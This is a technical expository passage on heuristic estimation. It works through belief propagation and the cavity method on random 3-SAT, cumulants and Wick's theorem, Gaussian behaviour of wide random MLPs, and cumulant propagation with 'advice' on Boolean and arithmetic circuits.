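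The structures on a useful list would need averages that are easy to compute, and a theorem would have to show that nothing outside the list can make the independence estimate wrong. Nobody knows such a list for general circuits.

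## Belief propagation and the cavity method

Belief propagation is an algorithm that estimates probabilities in large systems of constraints. It is nearly a working heuristic estimator, because it takes an exact definition of a system, presumes independence at every step and returns numbers. The cavity method, from statistical physics, applies the same reasoning to random systems as their size grows without limit. Christiano and colleagues cite Mézard and Zecchina's use of it in *Random K-satisfiability problem* (2002) as an existing example of a heuristic argument.

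### Messages on a factor graph

A factor graph has a node for each variable and each constraint, with a link wherever a constraint involves a variable. Many of the constraints below are clauses such as "x or y", which is false only when x and y are both false. A solution makes every clause true, and we want to know how likely a given variable is to be true in a random solution.

Belief propagation computes two messages for each link. The message from variable i to constraint a, p_ia(v), estimates the probability that i would have the value v if a were not there. The message from a to i, q_ai(v), estimates the probability that a holds when i has the value v. Let f_a equal 1 when a holds and 0 otherwise. Then the updates are

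q_ai(v) = the sum of f_a(v, w) × ∏ p_ja(w_j) over all settings w of a's other variables j,

p_ia(v) = ∏ q_bi(v) / (∏ q_bi(true) + ∏ q_bi(false)), with each product over every constraint b on i except a.

Each product relies on the presumption of independence. The algorithm starts with every p at one half and repeats the updates until the messages stop changing. The final estimate for i uses the second formula with every constraint included.

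In the formula "(x or y) and (y or z)", x appears in only one clause, so its message is one half. If y is true, "x or y" holds, and if y is false, it holds with probability one half. The same is true of "y or z". The products for y being true and y being false are therefore 1 and 1/4, and y is true with probability 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5. This is correct, since the formula has five solutions and y is true in four of them. Belief propagation is exact whenever the factor graph is a tree (a graph with no loops), because removing a variable then disconnects its neighbours from one another.

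Suppose a formula consists of "x or y" written twice. It has three solutions, and x is true in two of them. The factor graph has a loop, from x through one copy of the clause to y and back through the other copy, so the algorithm counts the same evidence twice. The messages converge where p = 1/(1 + p), at about 0.618, and the estimated probability that x is true is 1/(1 + p²), or 72.4%, instead of 66.7%.

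Longer loops can cause much smaller errors. If the variables form a ring with an "or" clause between each pair of neighbours, the messages satisfy the same equation, so belief propagation gives 72.4% whatever the ring's length. The exact probability is 75% for three variables, but for ten it is within 0.01 percentage points of the estimate, because the influence of one variable on another weakens with distance along the ring.

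In some rings, the evidence a variable sends around the ring does not fade before it returns. Suppose neighbouring variables must be equal, and one variable, x, also appears in the clause "x or w", where w appears nowhere else. The correct odds that x is true are 2 to 1. Belief propagation carries these odds around the ring in both directions and then treats them as new evidence about x. Its estimate of the odds rises to 8 to 1 after one lap and 32 to 1 after two, and it keeps growing, however long the ring is.

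### The cavity assumption

Removing a variable from a formula leaves a cavity. The cavity assumption is that the variables that shared clauses with it are independent in the formula that remains. This resembles Tao's advanced heuristic, which presumes independence after accounting for a known cause of correlation. Short loops are rare in a large random formula, so any remaining path between these variables is usually long, and the assumption is reasonable if influence fades with distance.

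The Bethe formula uses the same messages to estimate the number of solutions:

number of solutions ≈ ∏ V_i / ∏ C_a^(k − 1).

Here k is the number of variables in clause a. V_i is the sum, over the two values of v, of the product of q_ai(v) over all clauses a containing i. C_a is the probability that a holds when its variables take values independently according to their messages to a. The product of the V_i includes each clause k times, and the division removes the extra k − 1.

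For "x or y" and "y or z", V_x and V_z are each 5/3, V_y is 5/4, and each clause has C_a = 5/6. The formula gives (5/3 × 5/4 × 5/3)/(5/6 × 5/6) = 5, which is exact. For "x or y" written twice, it gives 2.62 instead of 3.

### Random 3-SAT

In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three randomly chosen variables and negates each of them with probability one half. A large formula almost surely has a solution if it has few clauses per variable, and almost surely has none if it has many. The problem is to find the ratio at which this changes.

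Any given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average shrinks to zero once m/n exceeds ln 2/ln(8/7), or about 5.19, so the threshold cannot be higher. The cavity method puts it near 4.267.

The naive count fails for the same reason the average failed in the second moment method's example of a foursome with an extra edge. With 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, the average number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, although almost all such formulas have none. The few formulas that have solutions tend to have enormous numbers of them, because many variables can usually change without making any clause false, and these few formulas raise the average. The Bethe formula avoids this error by estimating the logarithm of the number of solutions for a typical formula.

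Near the threshold, however, the cavity assumption fails. Mézard and Zecchina identified an intermediate phase in which formulas still have solutions, but these fall into separate clusters. Within a cluster, one can get from any solution to any other by changing a few variables at a time, but moving to another cluster means changing a sizeable share of the variables at once. Many variables are also frozen, meaning they have the same value throughout a cluster. The value of one frozen variable is then evidence about which cluster a solution belongs to, and so, as in the ring of equal variables, it is evidence about other variables however far away they are, provided they are frozen too.

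Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking. Replicas are independently drawn solutions of the same formula. When replica symmetry holds, any two replicas typically agree on about the same share of variables, but when it breaks, the share depends on which clusters they come from. One-step replica symmetry breaking means a single level of clusters, and further steps add clusters within clusters.

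### Survey propagation

Survey propagation repairs the assumption by applying it within each cluster and then counting clusters instead of solutions. Its messages, called surveys, describe how often an event occurs across the clusters. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) write out the calculation in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*.

A clause forces one of its literals (variables or negated variables) to be true when its other clauses' demands make the remaining two false. If those two are forced false with probabilities u₁ and u₂, the clause applies this pressure with probability u₁u₂. Let A be the probability that no clause forces a given variable to be true, and B the probability that none forces it to be false. Both are products of terms of the form 1 − u₁u₂, because the calculation treats the clauses as independent. The new probabilities are

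- forced true: (1 − A)B/z
- forced false: A(1 − B)/z
- free: AB/z

where z = A + B − AB. Dividing by z excludes the cases where a variable would have to be both true and false.

Suppose every u is one half, so that each clause exerts pressure with probability 1/4. A variable that appears unnegated in two clauses and negated in one has A = 9/16 and B = 3/4. It is forced true with probability 37%, forced false with probability 16%, and free with probability 47%.

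The logarithm of the number of clusters, divided by the number of variables, is called the complexity. Its formula has the same form as Bethe's:

complexity = E[ln z] − 2r·E[ln(1 − u₁u₂u₃)],

where r is the number of clauses per variable and the averages are over a typical random formula. The predicted threshold is where the complexity reaches zero, which Achlioptas and Vorobyev calculate to be 4.26678429 for 3-SAT.

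Survey propagation can also search for a solution to a particular formula. *Optimization and Physics* describes a procedure that runs it, fixes the variable with the strongest bias, and repeats on the smaller formula that remains. According to *A New Look at Survey Propagation and its Generalizations*, the method appeared to work on very large formulas close to the threshold, where other local algorithms typically failed. Aurell, Gordon and Kirkpatrick, in *Comparing Beliefs, Surveys and Random Walks*, derived both belief propagation and survey propagation from probability arguments alone, without using physics.

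### What mathematicians have proved

Václav Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that random k-SAT, in which each clause has k variables, has a fixed threshold for every k. They proved it for k = 2, where the threshold is one clause per variable. Ehud Friedgut later proved that the change from solvable to unsolvable becomes abrupt as the number of variables n grows, but he did not prove that it settles at a fixed ratio of clauses to variables.

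Ding, Sly and Sun (2022), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved that for all sufficiently large k there is a fixed threshold at exactly the value that one-step replica symmetry breaking predicts. They did not say how large k must be. Achlioptas and Vorobyev note that even the upper-bound half of the proof, as written, requires k ≥ 3,269.

In 2026 Carenini proved that a fixed threshold exists for every k ≥ 3, and OpenAI soon produced a second proof with an internal AI model. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) explains the second proof. A new clause eliminates all the remaining solutions only if each of its k variables has the same value in every one of them, and that value fails to satisfy the clause. If f variables have the same value in every remaining solution, a random clause eliminates them all with probability (f/2n)ᵏ.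 The proof shows that f is on average at most about n^(1/k), and uses this to show that the point at which a growing formula loses its last solution varies little. Neither proof gives the threshold's value.

The best upper bounds come from interpolation, which turns an independence assumption into a proof. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, replaces two literals of each clause with biased coin tosses. If both come up false, the remaining literal must be true. After all the replacements, every constraint involves only one variable, and it is easy to bound how many of them any assignment must break. The comparison always goes in the same direction because

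B³ − 3BC² + 2C³ = (B − C)²(B + 2C) ≥ 0

for any non-negative B and C. In the proof, B depends on the formula and C on the coins. A poor choice of coins therefore gives a weak bound, but never a false one.

The previous best upper bound on the 3-SAT threshold was 4.4898. Vorobyev lowered it to 4.268 using coins with only three different biases, and formalized the proof in Lean. Achlioptas and Vorobyev then used the surveys to choose the coins, and proved that the threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction for every k ≥ 3. Their bound for 3-SAT is 4.26678429403.

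The best lower bound for 3-SAT that Vorobyev lists is 3.52, which comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions. The cavity prediction is a proven upper bound on the threshold, but nobody has proved that solutions exist all the way up to it. In *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, Panchenko (2026) proved that a more general cavity formula, which allows any number of levels of clusters, gives the exact threshold for every k from 3 upwards. Whether one level is always enough remains open. Gamarnik adds that mathematicians have confirmed many values from the replica symmetry breaking method, but the method still lacks a rigorous justification.

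### As a heuristic estimator

Belief propagation is mechanistic in ARC's sense, since it works from the constraints rather than from sampled solutions. It is also fast, because one round of updates for 3-SAT takes time roughly proportional to the number of links. For random 2-SAT below the threshold, mathematicians have proved that the probabilities it computes become exact as the formula grows.

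These successes depend on the formulas being random. In *Constraint Satisfaction by Survey Propagation*, Braunstein, Mézard and colleagues say they designed their algorithm for typical instances of random problems. A particular formula may contain short loops or rigid connections that a random one would almost never have, and the messages can converge to wrong values with no sign of an error.

For a Boolean circuit with random inputs, belief propagation reduces to treating the inputs of every gate as independent. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which two AND gates, each of which outputs 1 with probability 3/8, feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ. The estimated probability that the XOR gate outputs 1 is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the AND gates share an input and so tend to agree, but the calculation finishes normally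 with no sign of the error.

The algorithm also cannot accept an argument that the input is shared. Someone who notices a loop can redraw the factor graph by hand, for example by replacing the constraints in the ring of equal variables with a single constraint on the whole ring. The graph is then a tree, and belief propagation gives the correct odds of 2 to 1. But the computation needed to handle a merged constraint generally grows exponentially with the number of variables in it, and the algorithm does not determine which constraints to merge.

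The Bethe estimate also violates the rule that quantities proved equal must have equal estimates. Repeating a clause provably does not change the number of solutions, yet repeating "x or y" lowers the estimate from 3 to 2.62.

Christiano and colleagues borrow the idea of presuming that quantities are independent given those between them. They consider five quantities in a row, y₁ to y₅, each with variance 1. Neighbours have a covariance of 0.9, and nobody has computed the other covariances. If we set those to zero, the estimated variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is −2.2, which is impossible. If we instead presume that each quantity affects distant ones only through those between them, the covariance at distance d is 0.9ᵈ and the estimate is about 1.06. Such an estimate is quick to compute when the known covariances form a tree, but they do not know whether the method extends to other patterns.

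## Cumulants and Wick's theorem

Cumulants split the average of a product into contributions from single factors, pairs, triples and so on. Statisticians have used them since the nineteenth century, and physicists use them to study gases and quantum fields. Christiano and colleagues use them to extend the presumption of independence from pairs of quantities to larger groups, and ARC's later work on neural networks depends on them.

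### The sum over partitions

A partition divides a set into groups so that each member is in exactly one group. The following rule defines the joint cumulants, written κ:

E[X₁X₂...Xₙ] = the sum, over all partitions of the n variables, of the product of the groups' cumulants.

A single variable has only one partition, so κ(X) = E[X]. Two variables can be in separate groups or in the same group, so E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + κ(X, Y), and κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Three variables have five partitions, and solving for the cumulant of all three gives

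κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − E[X]κ(Y, Z) − E[Y]κ(X, Z) − E[Z]κ(X, Y).

The subtracted terms are the part that smaller groups account for.

The three coins that illustrated dependency graphs also give an example of a purely three-way relation. Each pair of coins scores 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Each score averages zero and any two scores are independent, so every subtracted term in their joint cumulant is zero. But the number of mismatched pairs is always 0 or 2, so the product of the three scores is always 1, and their joint cumulant is therefore 1.

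### The logarithm of the moment generating function

An equivalent definition makes the main properties of cumulants easier to see. The moment generating function of X₁, ..., Xₙ is

M = E[exp(t₁X₁ + t₂X₂ + ... + tₙXₙ)],

where the t's are ordinary numbers. If we expand M as a power series, the coefficient of t₁t₂...tₙ is E[X₁X₂...Xₙ]. The coefficient of the same product in ln M is κ(X₁, ..., Xₙ).

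To see why, let K = ln M, so that M = 1 + K + K²/2! + K³/3! + .... We get a term in t₁t₂...tₙ from Kᵐ/m! by taking one term from each of the m factors of K so that together they contain every t exactly once. This divides the variables into m groups. Each division arises in m! orders, which cancels the m! in the denominator, so the total is the sum over partitions.

If some of the variables are independent of all the others, then M is the product of two functions, one for each set, and ln M is the sum of their logarithms. No term of this sum contains t's from both sets, so any cumulant that mixes the two sets is zero. For the same reason, the cumulants of independent variables add, so the third cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their third cumulants. Constants factor out, so κ(cX, Y, Z) = cκ(X, Y, Z).

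### Presuming that there is no interaction

For bounded variables, the converse also holds. If every cumulant that involves both X and Y and no other variable is zero, including ones with repeats such as κ(X, X, Y), then X and Y are independent. Christiano and colleagues generalise this condition by saying that n variables have no n-way interaction if every cumulant involving all n of them, and no others, is zero. Unless someone has noticed such an interaction, they guess that there is none. For two variables, this is the ordinary presumption of independence.

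For example, suppose three conditions each hold half the time, and any two of them hold together 30% of the time. The covariance of each pair is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. If there is no three-way interaction, all three hold with probability 0.125 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 20%. Ignoring the covariances would give 12.5%. For the three coin scores, assuming no three-way interaction gives an average product of 0, which we can correct to 1 once we notice that mismatches come in twos.

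Christiano and colleagues consider this guess better than nothing, but they do not think it is the right one.

### Wick's theorem

The cumulants of normal (Gaussian) variables are especially simple. For a standard normal variable, M is the average of e^(tx) over a density proportional to e^(−x²/2). Since

tx − x²/2 = t²/2 − (x − t)²/2,

multiplying the density by e^(tx) shifts it by t and scales it by e^(t²/2). The shifted density still has a total of 1, so ln M = t²/2.

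Variables are jointly normal if every weighted sum of them is normal. If their means are zero, the same calculation shows that ln M is half the variance of t₁X₁ + ... + tₙXₙ. This variance contains only products of two t's, so every cumulant of three or more variables is zero. Non-zero means would add only terms with a single t.

When the means are zero, groups of one contribute nothing to the sum over partitions, and neither do groups of three or more. Only partitions into pairs remain, which proves the formula that Christiano and colleagues used when merging estimates for products of normal variables. For four variables, it is

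E[ABCD] = κ(A, B)κ(C, D) + κ(A, C)κ(B, D) + κ(A, D)κ(B, C).

Physicists call this sum over pairings Wick's theorem, and statisticians call it Isserlis's theorem. Leon Isserlis published it decades before Gian Carlo Wick found a version for quantum fields in 1950. An odd number of variables has no complete pairing, so the average of their product is zero. With six variables, the first can pair with any of the five others, the next unpaired one with any of three, and the last two with each other. That makes 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 pairings, so the average sixth power of a standard normal variable is 15.

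Suppose the variables A, B, C and D have mean zero, and we otherwise know only that A and B have covariance 1, as do C and D. Of the three pairings, only the one that matches A with B and C with D contributes, so the estimate of E[ABCD] is 1. Multiplying the four means would give 0. Christiano and colleagues object that this ignores the two covariances, which are a strong reason to expect a non-zero answer.

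### A sixth moment

Larger groups contribute when a variable is not normal. Let X have mean zero, and let κᵣ be the joint cumulant of r copies of X. Six copies have 203 partitions, but 162 of these contain a group of one and contribute nothing. The other 41 are

- 15 partitions into three pairs, each contributing κ₂³
- 10 partitions into two groups of three, each contributing κ₃²
- 15 partitions into a pair and a group of four, each contributing κ₂κ₄
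- one partition with all six together, contributing κ₆.

The sixth moment is therefore

E[X⁶] = 15κ₂³ + 10κ₃² + 15κ₂κ₄ + κ₆.

If X is the score of a fair coin that gives 1 or −1, its cumulants include κ₂ = 1, κ₃ = 0, κ₄ = −2 and κ₆ = 16. The formula for E[X⁶] gives 15 + 0 − 30 + 16 = 1, which is correct because X⁶ is always 1. But if we haven't computed κ₆ and presume it is zero, the estimate is −15, which is impossible because X⁶ can't be negative.

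The normal distribution is the only one with finitely many non-zero cumulants. Setting every cumulant above some order to zero is therefore always an approximation for a non-normal variable, and it is useful only when the neglected cumulants have little effect.

### Diagrams

Diagrams help us keep track of partitions. For each partition, we draw a point for each factor of the product and join the points in each group. The value of a diagram is the product of its groups' cumulants, and the average of the original product is the sum of all the diagrams' values.

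Diagrams also give the cumulants of variables that are themselves products, such as κ(AB, C). We draw a circle around the points that belong to the same product, so A and B share a circle and C has its own. A diagram is connected if we can get from any point to any other by moving within circles and within joined groups. The cumulant is the sum over connected diagrams only. Two of the five partitions of A, B and C leave C by itself, and the other three give

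κ(AB, C) = κ(A, B, C) + E[A]κ(B, C) + E[B]κ(A, C).

Similarly, if A and B are jointly normal with mean zero, the diagram for κ(A², B²) has two points labelled A in one circle and two labelled B in another. Pairing A with A and B with B leaves the circles unconnected, so that pairing doesn't count. The two ways of pairing each A with a B connect the circles, and each contributes κ(A, B)², so the covariance of A² and B² is 2κ(A, B)².

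In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove this rule for use on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a type of neural network. They expand the average of the whole product twice, first treating each circle as a single variable and then treating each point as a separate variable. In the second expansion, they group the diagrams by which circles they connect, so both expansions become sums over partitions of the circles. Averages determine cumulants uniquely, so the cumulant of each group of circles must equal the sum of the diagrams that connect that group. These diagrams are essentially the cluster-expansion diagrams of statistical physics, except that a joined group can contain more than two points.

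### Hermite polynomials

An MLP alternates between multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The diagram rule covers powers, and therefore polynomials, but ReLU has a corner at zero, so it is not a polynomial.

Replacing even a smooth function with the first few terms of its power series would not work well. We can add a pair of points to any circle of a diagram and join them to each other, which multiplies the diagram's value by a variance. This variance does not shrink as the network gets wider. Infinitely many diagrams can therefore be of comparable size, and any finite selection leaves out important ones.

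Hermite polynomials avoid this problem. The first five are

He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

The Hermite polynomial Heₖ(z) is zᵏ with corrections that cancel every pairing among its own k copies of z. For example, He₂(z) = z² − 1, where the 1 is the variance that would come from pairing the two copies of z. If Z is standard normal, the average of Heⱼ(Z)Heₖ(Z) is therefore the number of ways to pair the j copies of Z in the first factor one-to-one with the k copies in the second. This number is 0 if j and k differ, and k! if they are equal.

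Any function φ for which φ(Z)² has a finite average has an expansion

φ(z) = c₀ + c₁He₁(z) + c₂He₂(z)/2! + c₃He₃(z)/3! + ...,

where cₖ is the average of φ(Z)Heₖ(Z). If we stop at some degree, the result is the polynomial of at most that degree with the smallest mean squared error for normal inputs. For ReLU, this gives

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3).

The average of ReLU(Z)² is one half. The terms up to He₂ account for 97.7% of it, and adding He₄ brings this to 99.1%. The coefficients change with the input's mean and variance, but c₁ is always the probability that the input is positive.

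The expansion also shows how a function changes covariances. If X and Y are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is ρ, counting pairings gives

Cov(φ(X), φ(Y)) = c₁²ρ + c₂²ρ²/2! + c₃²ρ³/3! + ....

For ReLU and ρ = 0.1, the covariance is 0.0258, and the first term is 0.025. But if X and Y are the same variable, ρ is 1, so its powers no longer shrink the higher terms. The covariance is then the variance of ReLU(X), which is 0.341, and the first term is only 0.25. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances directly from the averages of φ(X) and φ(X)², and use the expansion for pairs of different neurons.

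### Why wide random networks are nearly Gaussian

Wu and colleagues study networks in which every layer has n neurons, where n is the width. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The weights then stay fixed, and the network receives random normal inputs. Before the ReLU step, each neuron computes a weighted sum

Z = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + ... + wₙXₙ

of the previous layer's outputs.

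Suppose for now that the X's are independent and have the same distribution. Their cumulants then add, and the weights come out as factors, so

κᵣ(Z) = κᵣ(X)(w₁ʳ + w₂ʳ + ... + wₙʳ).

A typical weight is about √(2/n) in size. For r = 2, the bracket contains n positive terms of order 1/n, so the variance does not shrink with width. For r = 4, it contains n positive terms of order 1/n², which add up to order 1/n. For r = 3, the terms are of order 1/n^1.5 and have random signs, so they mostly cancel. Their sum is about √n times a single term, which is again of order 1/n.

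For example, suppose each X is the ReLU of a standard normal variable, so X has κ₃ = 0.326 and κ₄ = 0.280. At width 256, Z has a variance of about 0.68, a third cumulant of typical size 0.014, and a fourth cumulant of about 0.013. At four times the width, the third and fourth cumulants are about a quarter as large.

The outputs of a real layer are not independent, because they all depend on the same input. Wu and colleagues apply Wick's theorem to the weights to prove that the cumulants still shrink. A joint cumulant of r neurons' weighted sums, where the same neuron may appear more than once, is a sum of terms, each containing r weights. Each term of its square contains 2r weights. Averaging over the weights joins them into r pairs, each of which contributes a factor of 2/n. The remaining sum runs over the neurons of the previous layer, and each connected piece of the diagram contributes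 a factor of at most order n.

If the pairs join the two copies of the cumulant, there is one piece, and the squared cumulant is of order n^(1−r). There can be two pieces only if the weights pair up within each copy. Different neurons have independent weights, so this requires every neuron to appear an even number of times in the cumulant. The squared cumulant is then of order n^(2−r). Taking square roots gives these sizes, apart from constant factors:

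| Cumulant | Order of size | At n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of one neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 1/√n | 1/16 |
| Any third cumulant | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Fourth cumulant of one neuron, or of two neurons twice each | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Fourth cumulant of four different neurons | 1/n^1.5 | 1/4,096 |

The first layer provides a simple check. Its sums are exactly normal, and their covariance matrix is the weight matrix times its transpose. The sum of this matrix's squared entries expands into products of four weights, and the three ways of pairing the weights contribute 4n, 4 and 4n on average. About half of the total comes from the n variances, which are each about 2. The other half is spread over the n² − n covariances, so a typical covariance is about 2/√n in size, or 0.125 at width 256.

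The proof covers only networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU. Wu and colleagues expect the same sizes for ReLU. They also expect an estimate with a fixed number of terms to become more accurate as the width grows, but they do not expect the full sum of diagrams to converge at any fixed width, so adding terms at a given width may eventually make the estimate worse.

Earlier research on wide networks mostly held the input fixed and treated the weights as random, which also leads to nearly Gaussian outputs. But an average over random weights can't distinguish one network from another. The average output is then exactly zero, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive, whereas a particular network's average output over its inputs is generally not zero.

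The third cumulants are small because terms with random signs cancel. If training made all n terms of a third cumulant positive, their sum would be of order 1/√n instead of 1/n. A neuron that put all its weight on one non-Gaussian input would be no more Gaussian than that input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, specific higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network, and an estimator would need advice about which ones to track.

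## Propagating cumulants through a circuit

Christiano and colleagues proposed a simple test case for heuristic estimators, which is to estimate how often a boolean circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. This generalises checking whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables, and it involves no infinite sets or statements about all numbers. They hope it will be a step towards heuristic arguments in general, just as the logic of "and", "or" and "not" is a step towards the richer logic that mathematicians use.

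### Treating every gate as independent

The simplest estimator treats the two inputs of each gate as independent. If they equal 1 with probabilities p and q, an AND gate outputs 1 with probability pq, an OR gate with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), and an XOR gate with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Belief propagation reduces to this estimator on circuits.

The two AND gates and the XOR gate from the discussion of belief propagation belong to a circuit with three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, which outputs 1 only for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Six gates are enough to compute it:

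| Gate | Estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| a = z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| b = z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| c = z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| d = a AND c | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| e = b AND c | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| output = d XOR e | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The estimate goes wrong only at the last gate, because d and e share the input c. They are both 1 with probability 1/4, but assuming independence gives 9/64.

Suppose someone points out that d and e share the input c. When c is 1, d equals a and e equals b. If we treat a and b as independent, they differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/8. Since c is 1 half the time, the new estimate is 3/16, which is now too low. A second argument corrects it. When c is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so a and b differ exactly when z₂ is 0. That happens half the time, so the estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

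The circuit for SHA-256 reuses its intermediate values constantly, yet the same estimator seems to work well on it. It finds that almost every intermediate value is 1 half the time, which is the basis for the earlier estimate that a given input produces 256 zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the outputs for all 2²⁵⁶ inputs are independent, the probability that at least one is all zeros is

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

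Nobody can check this by search. The reason to believe it is that cryptographers try hard to remove any structure that would make such assumptions fail. Christiano and colleagues note that removing this structure is difficult, and that functions chosen merely because they look random are rarely secure.

As with belief propagation in general, the output doesn't show which circuits break the assumptions, and the estimator cannot incorporate corrections. If someone proved that two of SHA-256's output bits were almost always equal, the estimated probability for each input should double to about 2⁻²⁵⁵, and the 63% estimate should rise to about 86%. An estimator must track correlations to use such a proof.

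### Means, covariances and higher cumulants

Christiano and colleagues developed their method on arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply real numbers. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the goal is to estimate the average output. Here is a small example, whose first three lines come from their paper:

u = z₁ + z₂
v = 1 + z₂
w = u × v
s = z₂ × z₂
output = w × s

If we multiply everything out, the only term with a non-zero average is z₂⁴, so the true average is 3.

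*Mean propagation* tracks one number for each node, its estimated mean. It adds the means at a sum gate, which is always correct, and multiplies them at a product gate, which presumes independence. The means of u and v are 0 and 1, so the estimate for w is 0. The estimate for s is also 0, although a square of a standard normal variable averages 1. The final estimate is 0. (Wu and colleagues use the same name for a version that also tracks the average variance of each layer.)

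*Covariance propagation* also tracks the variance of each node and the covariance of each pair. For a product gate with inputs a and b, and any earlier node j, the updates are

E[ab] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

Cov(ab, j) = E[a]Cov(b, j) + E[b]Cov(a, j)

Var(ab) = Cov(a, b)² + 2E[a]E[b]Cov(a, b) + Var(a)Var(b) + E[b]²Var(a) + E[a]²Var(b).

The first line introduces no new error. The other two assume that the nodes are jointly normal, which makes their cumulants above the second order zero.

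In the example, u and v both contain z₂, so their covariance is 1. The mean of w is therefore 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct. The mean of s is also 1. The estimated covariance of s and w is 2 × E[z₂] × Cov(z₂, w), which is 0 because z₂ has mean zero. The estimated output is therefore 1 × 1 + 0 = 1.

Gabriel Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) describes covariance propagation as a repeated approximation. Each step computes the effect of an operation and then replaces the resulting distribution with the closest normal distribution, which has the same means and covariances.

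*Cumulant propagation* keeps the higher-order terms as well. For a product gate, the exact rule is

κ(ab, rest) = κ(a, b, rest) + the sum of κ(a, R₁) × κ(b, R₂),

where "rest" is any list of other nodes and the sum covers every way of dividing it into two parts, R₁ and R₂, either of which may be empty. (The pseudocode in the 2022 paper has a misprint here, with a in both factors.)

The covariance of s and w now includes the third cumulant κ(w, z₂, z₂). Since w is u × v, we can apply the rule again. Only the two terms that pair u with one copy of z₂ and v with the other are nonzero, and each equals Cov(u, z₂) × Cov(v, z₂) = 1. The third cumulant is therefore 2, so the covariance of s and w is 2, and the estimated output is 1 × 1 + 2 = 3, which is exact.

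The estimate can depend on how a circuit arranges its multiplications. Covariance propagation correctly gives 3 for the average of z⁴ if the circuit squares z and then squares the result, but it gives 1 if it multiplies by z one factor at a time. Tracking third cumulants removes this discrepancy, but similar ones remain at higher powers.

Christiano and colleagues report that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that higher cumulants improved them further. They published no figures and acknowledge that it is easy to construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than a default guess.

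### Advice about what to track

A circuit with 1,000 nodes has about 500,000 variances and covariances, 167 million third cumulants and 42 billion fourth cumulants. We can avoid computing most of them if we know which ones matter. In the faster version of the algorithm, an argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the algorithm sets all the others to zero. ARC calls such information "advice".

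The example circuit's eight nodes, including the inputs, the constant and the output, have 156 cumulants of second and third order. Six are enough for the exact answer: the variance of z₂, the covariances of u with z₂, v with z₂, u with v, and s with w, and the third cumulant κ(w, z₂, z₂). If the advice omits the third cumulant, the estimate reverts to 1.

The algorithm combines several arguments by merging their lists, so repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference. If the lists contain only covariances, the running time is proportional to the number of gates plus the number of covariances listed. For higher cumulants, it grows roughly as the square of the list's length.

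Tracking only selected cumulants saves the most work when a correlation involves many nodes at once. There are about 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 nodes out of 1,000, but an argument can include just the cumulant for the one group that matters and the smaller cumulants needed to compute it. A short list of cumulants may not always be enough, though. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues pointed out that computing the exact average of a product of n jointly normal variables is #P-hard, even when all their covariances are known.

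### Negative squares

Cumulant propagation is the candidate mentioned earlier that lacks only respect for proofs, because it can give a negative estimate for a square.

Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z. The advice doesn't mention the covariance of X and Z. Multiplying out the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

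The algorithm sets the missing covariance to zero and returns −1.2. But X and Z are both so strongly correlated with Y that their covariance with each other must be between 0.62 and 1.

Christiano and colleagues find it unsatisfying to simply replace a negative estimate with zero once someone points out that the quantity is a square. An average of zero would mean that X − 2Y + Z is always zero, and there is no reason to believe that. The replacement would also violate linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms still add to −1.2. Raising the covariance of X and Z to 0.6 would restore linearity, but the estimate for (X − 1.8Y + Z)² would then be −0.04.

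A better approach is to choose the distribution with maximum entropy, the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. Here it is a normal distribution in which X and Z are independent given Y. The missing covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate for the square is 0.42. The estimate for a square can never be negative under this approach, because it is an average over an actual distribution.

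Tracking every covariance also prevents the problem, since covariance propagation then describes a real normal distribution at every step. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may therefore not be very concerned, but they want a faster estimator. If a circuit multiplies m inputs by one m × m matrix and then another, finding the variances of all m outputs exactly requires full matrix multiplications. Tracking only about m covariances takes time proportional to m², about as long as reading the matrices.

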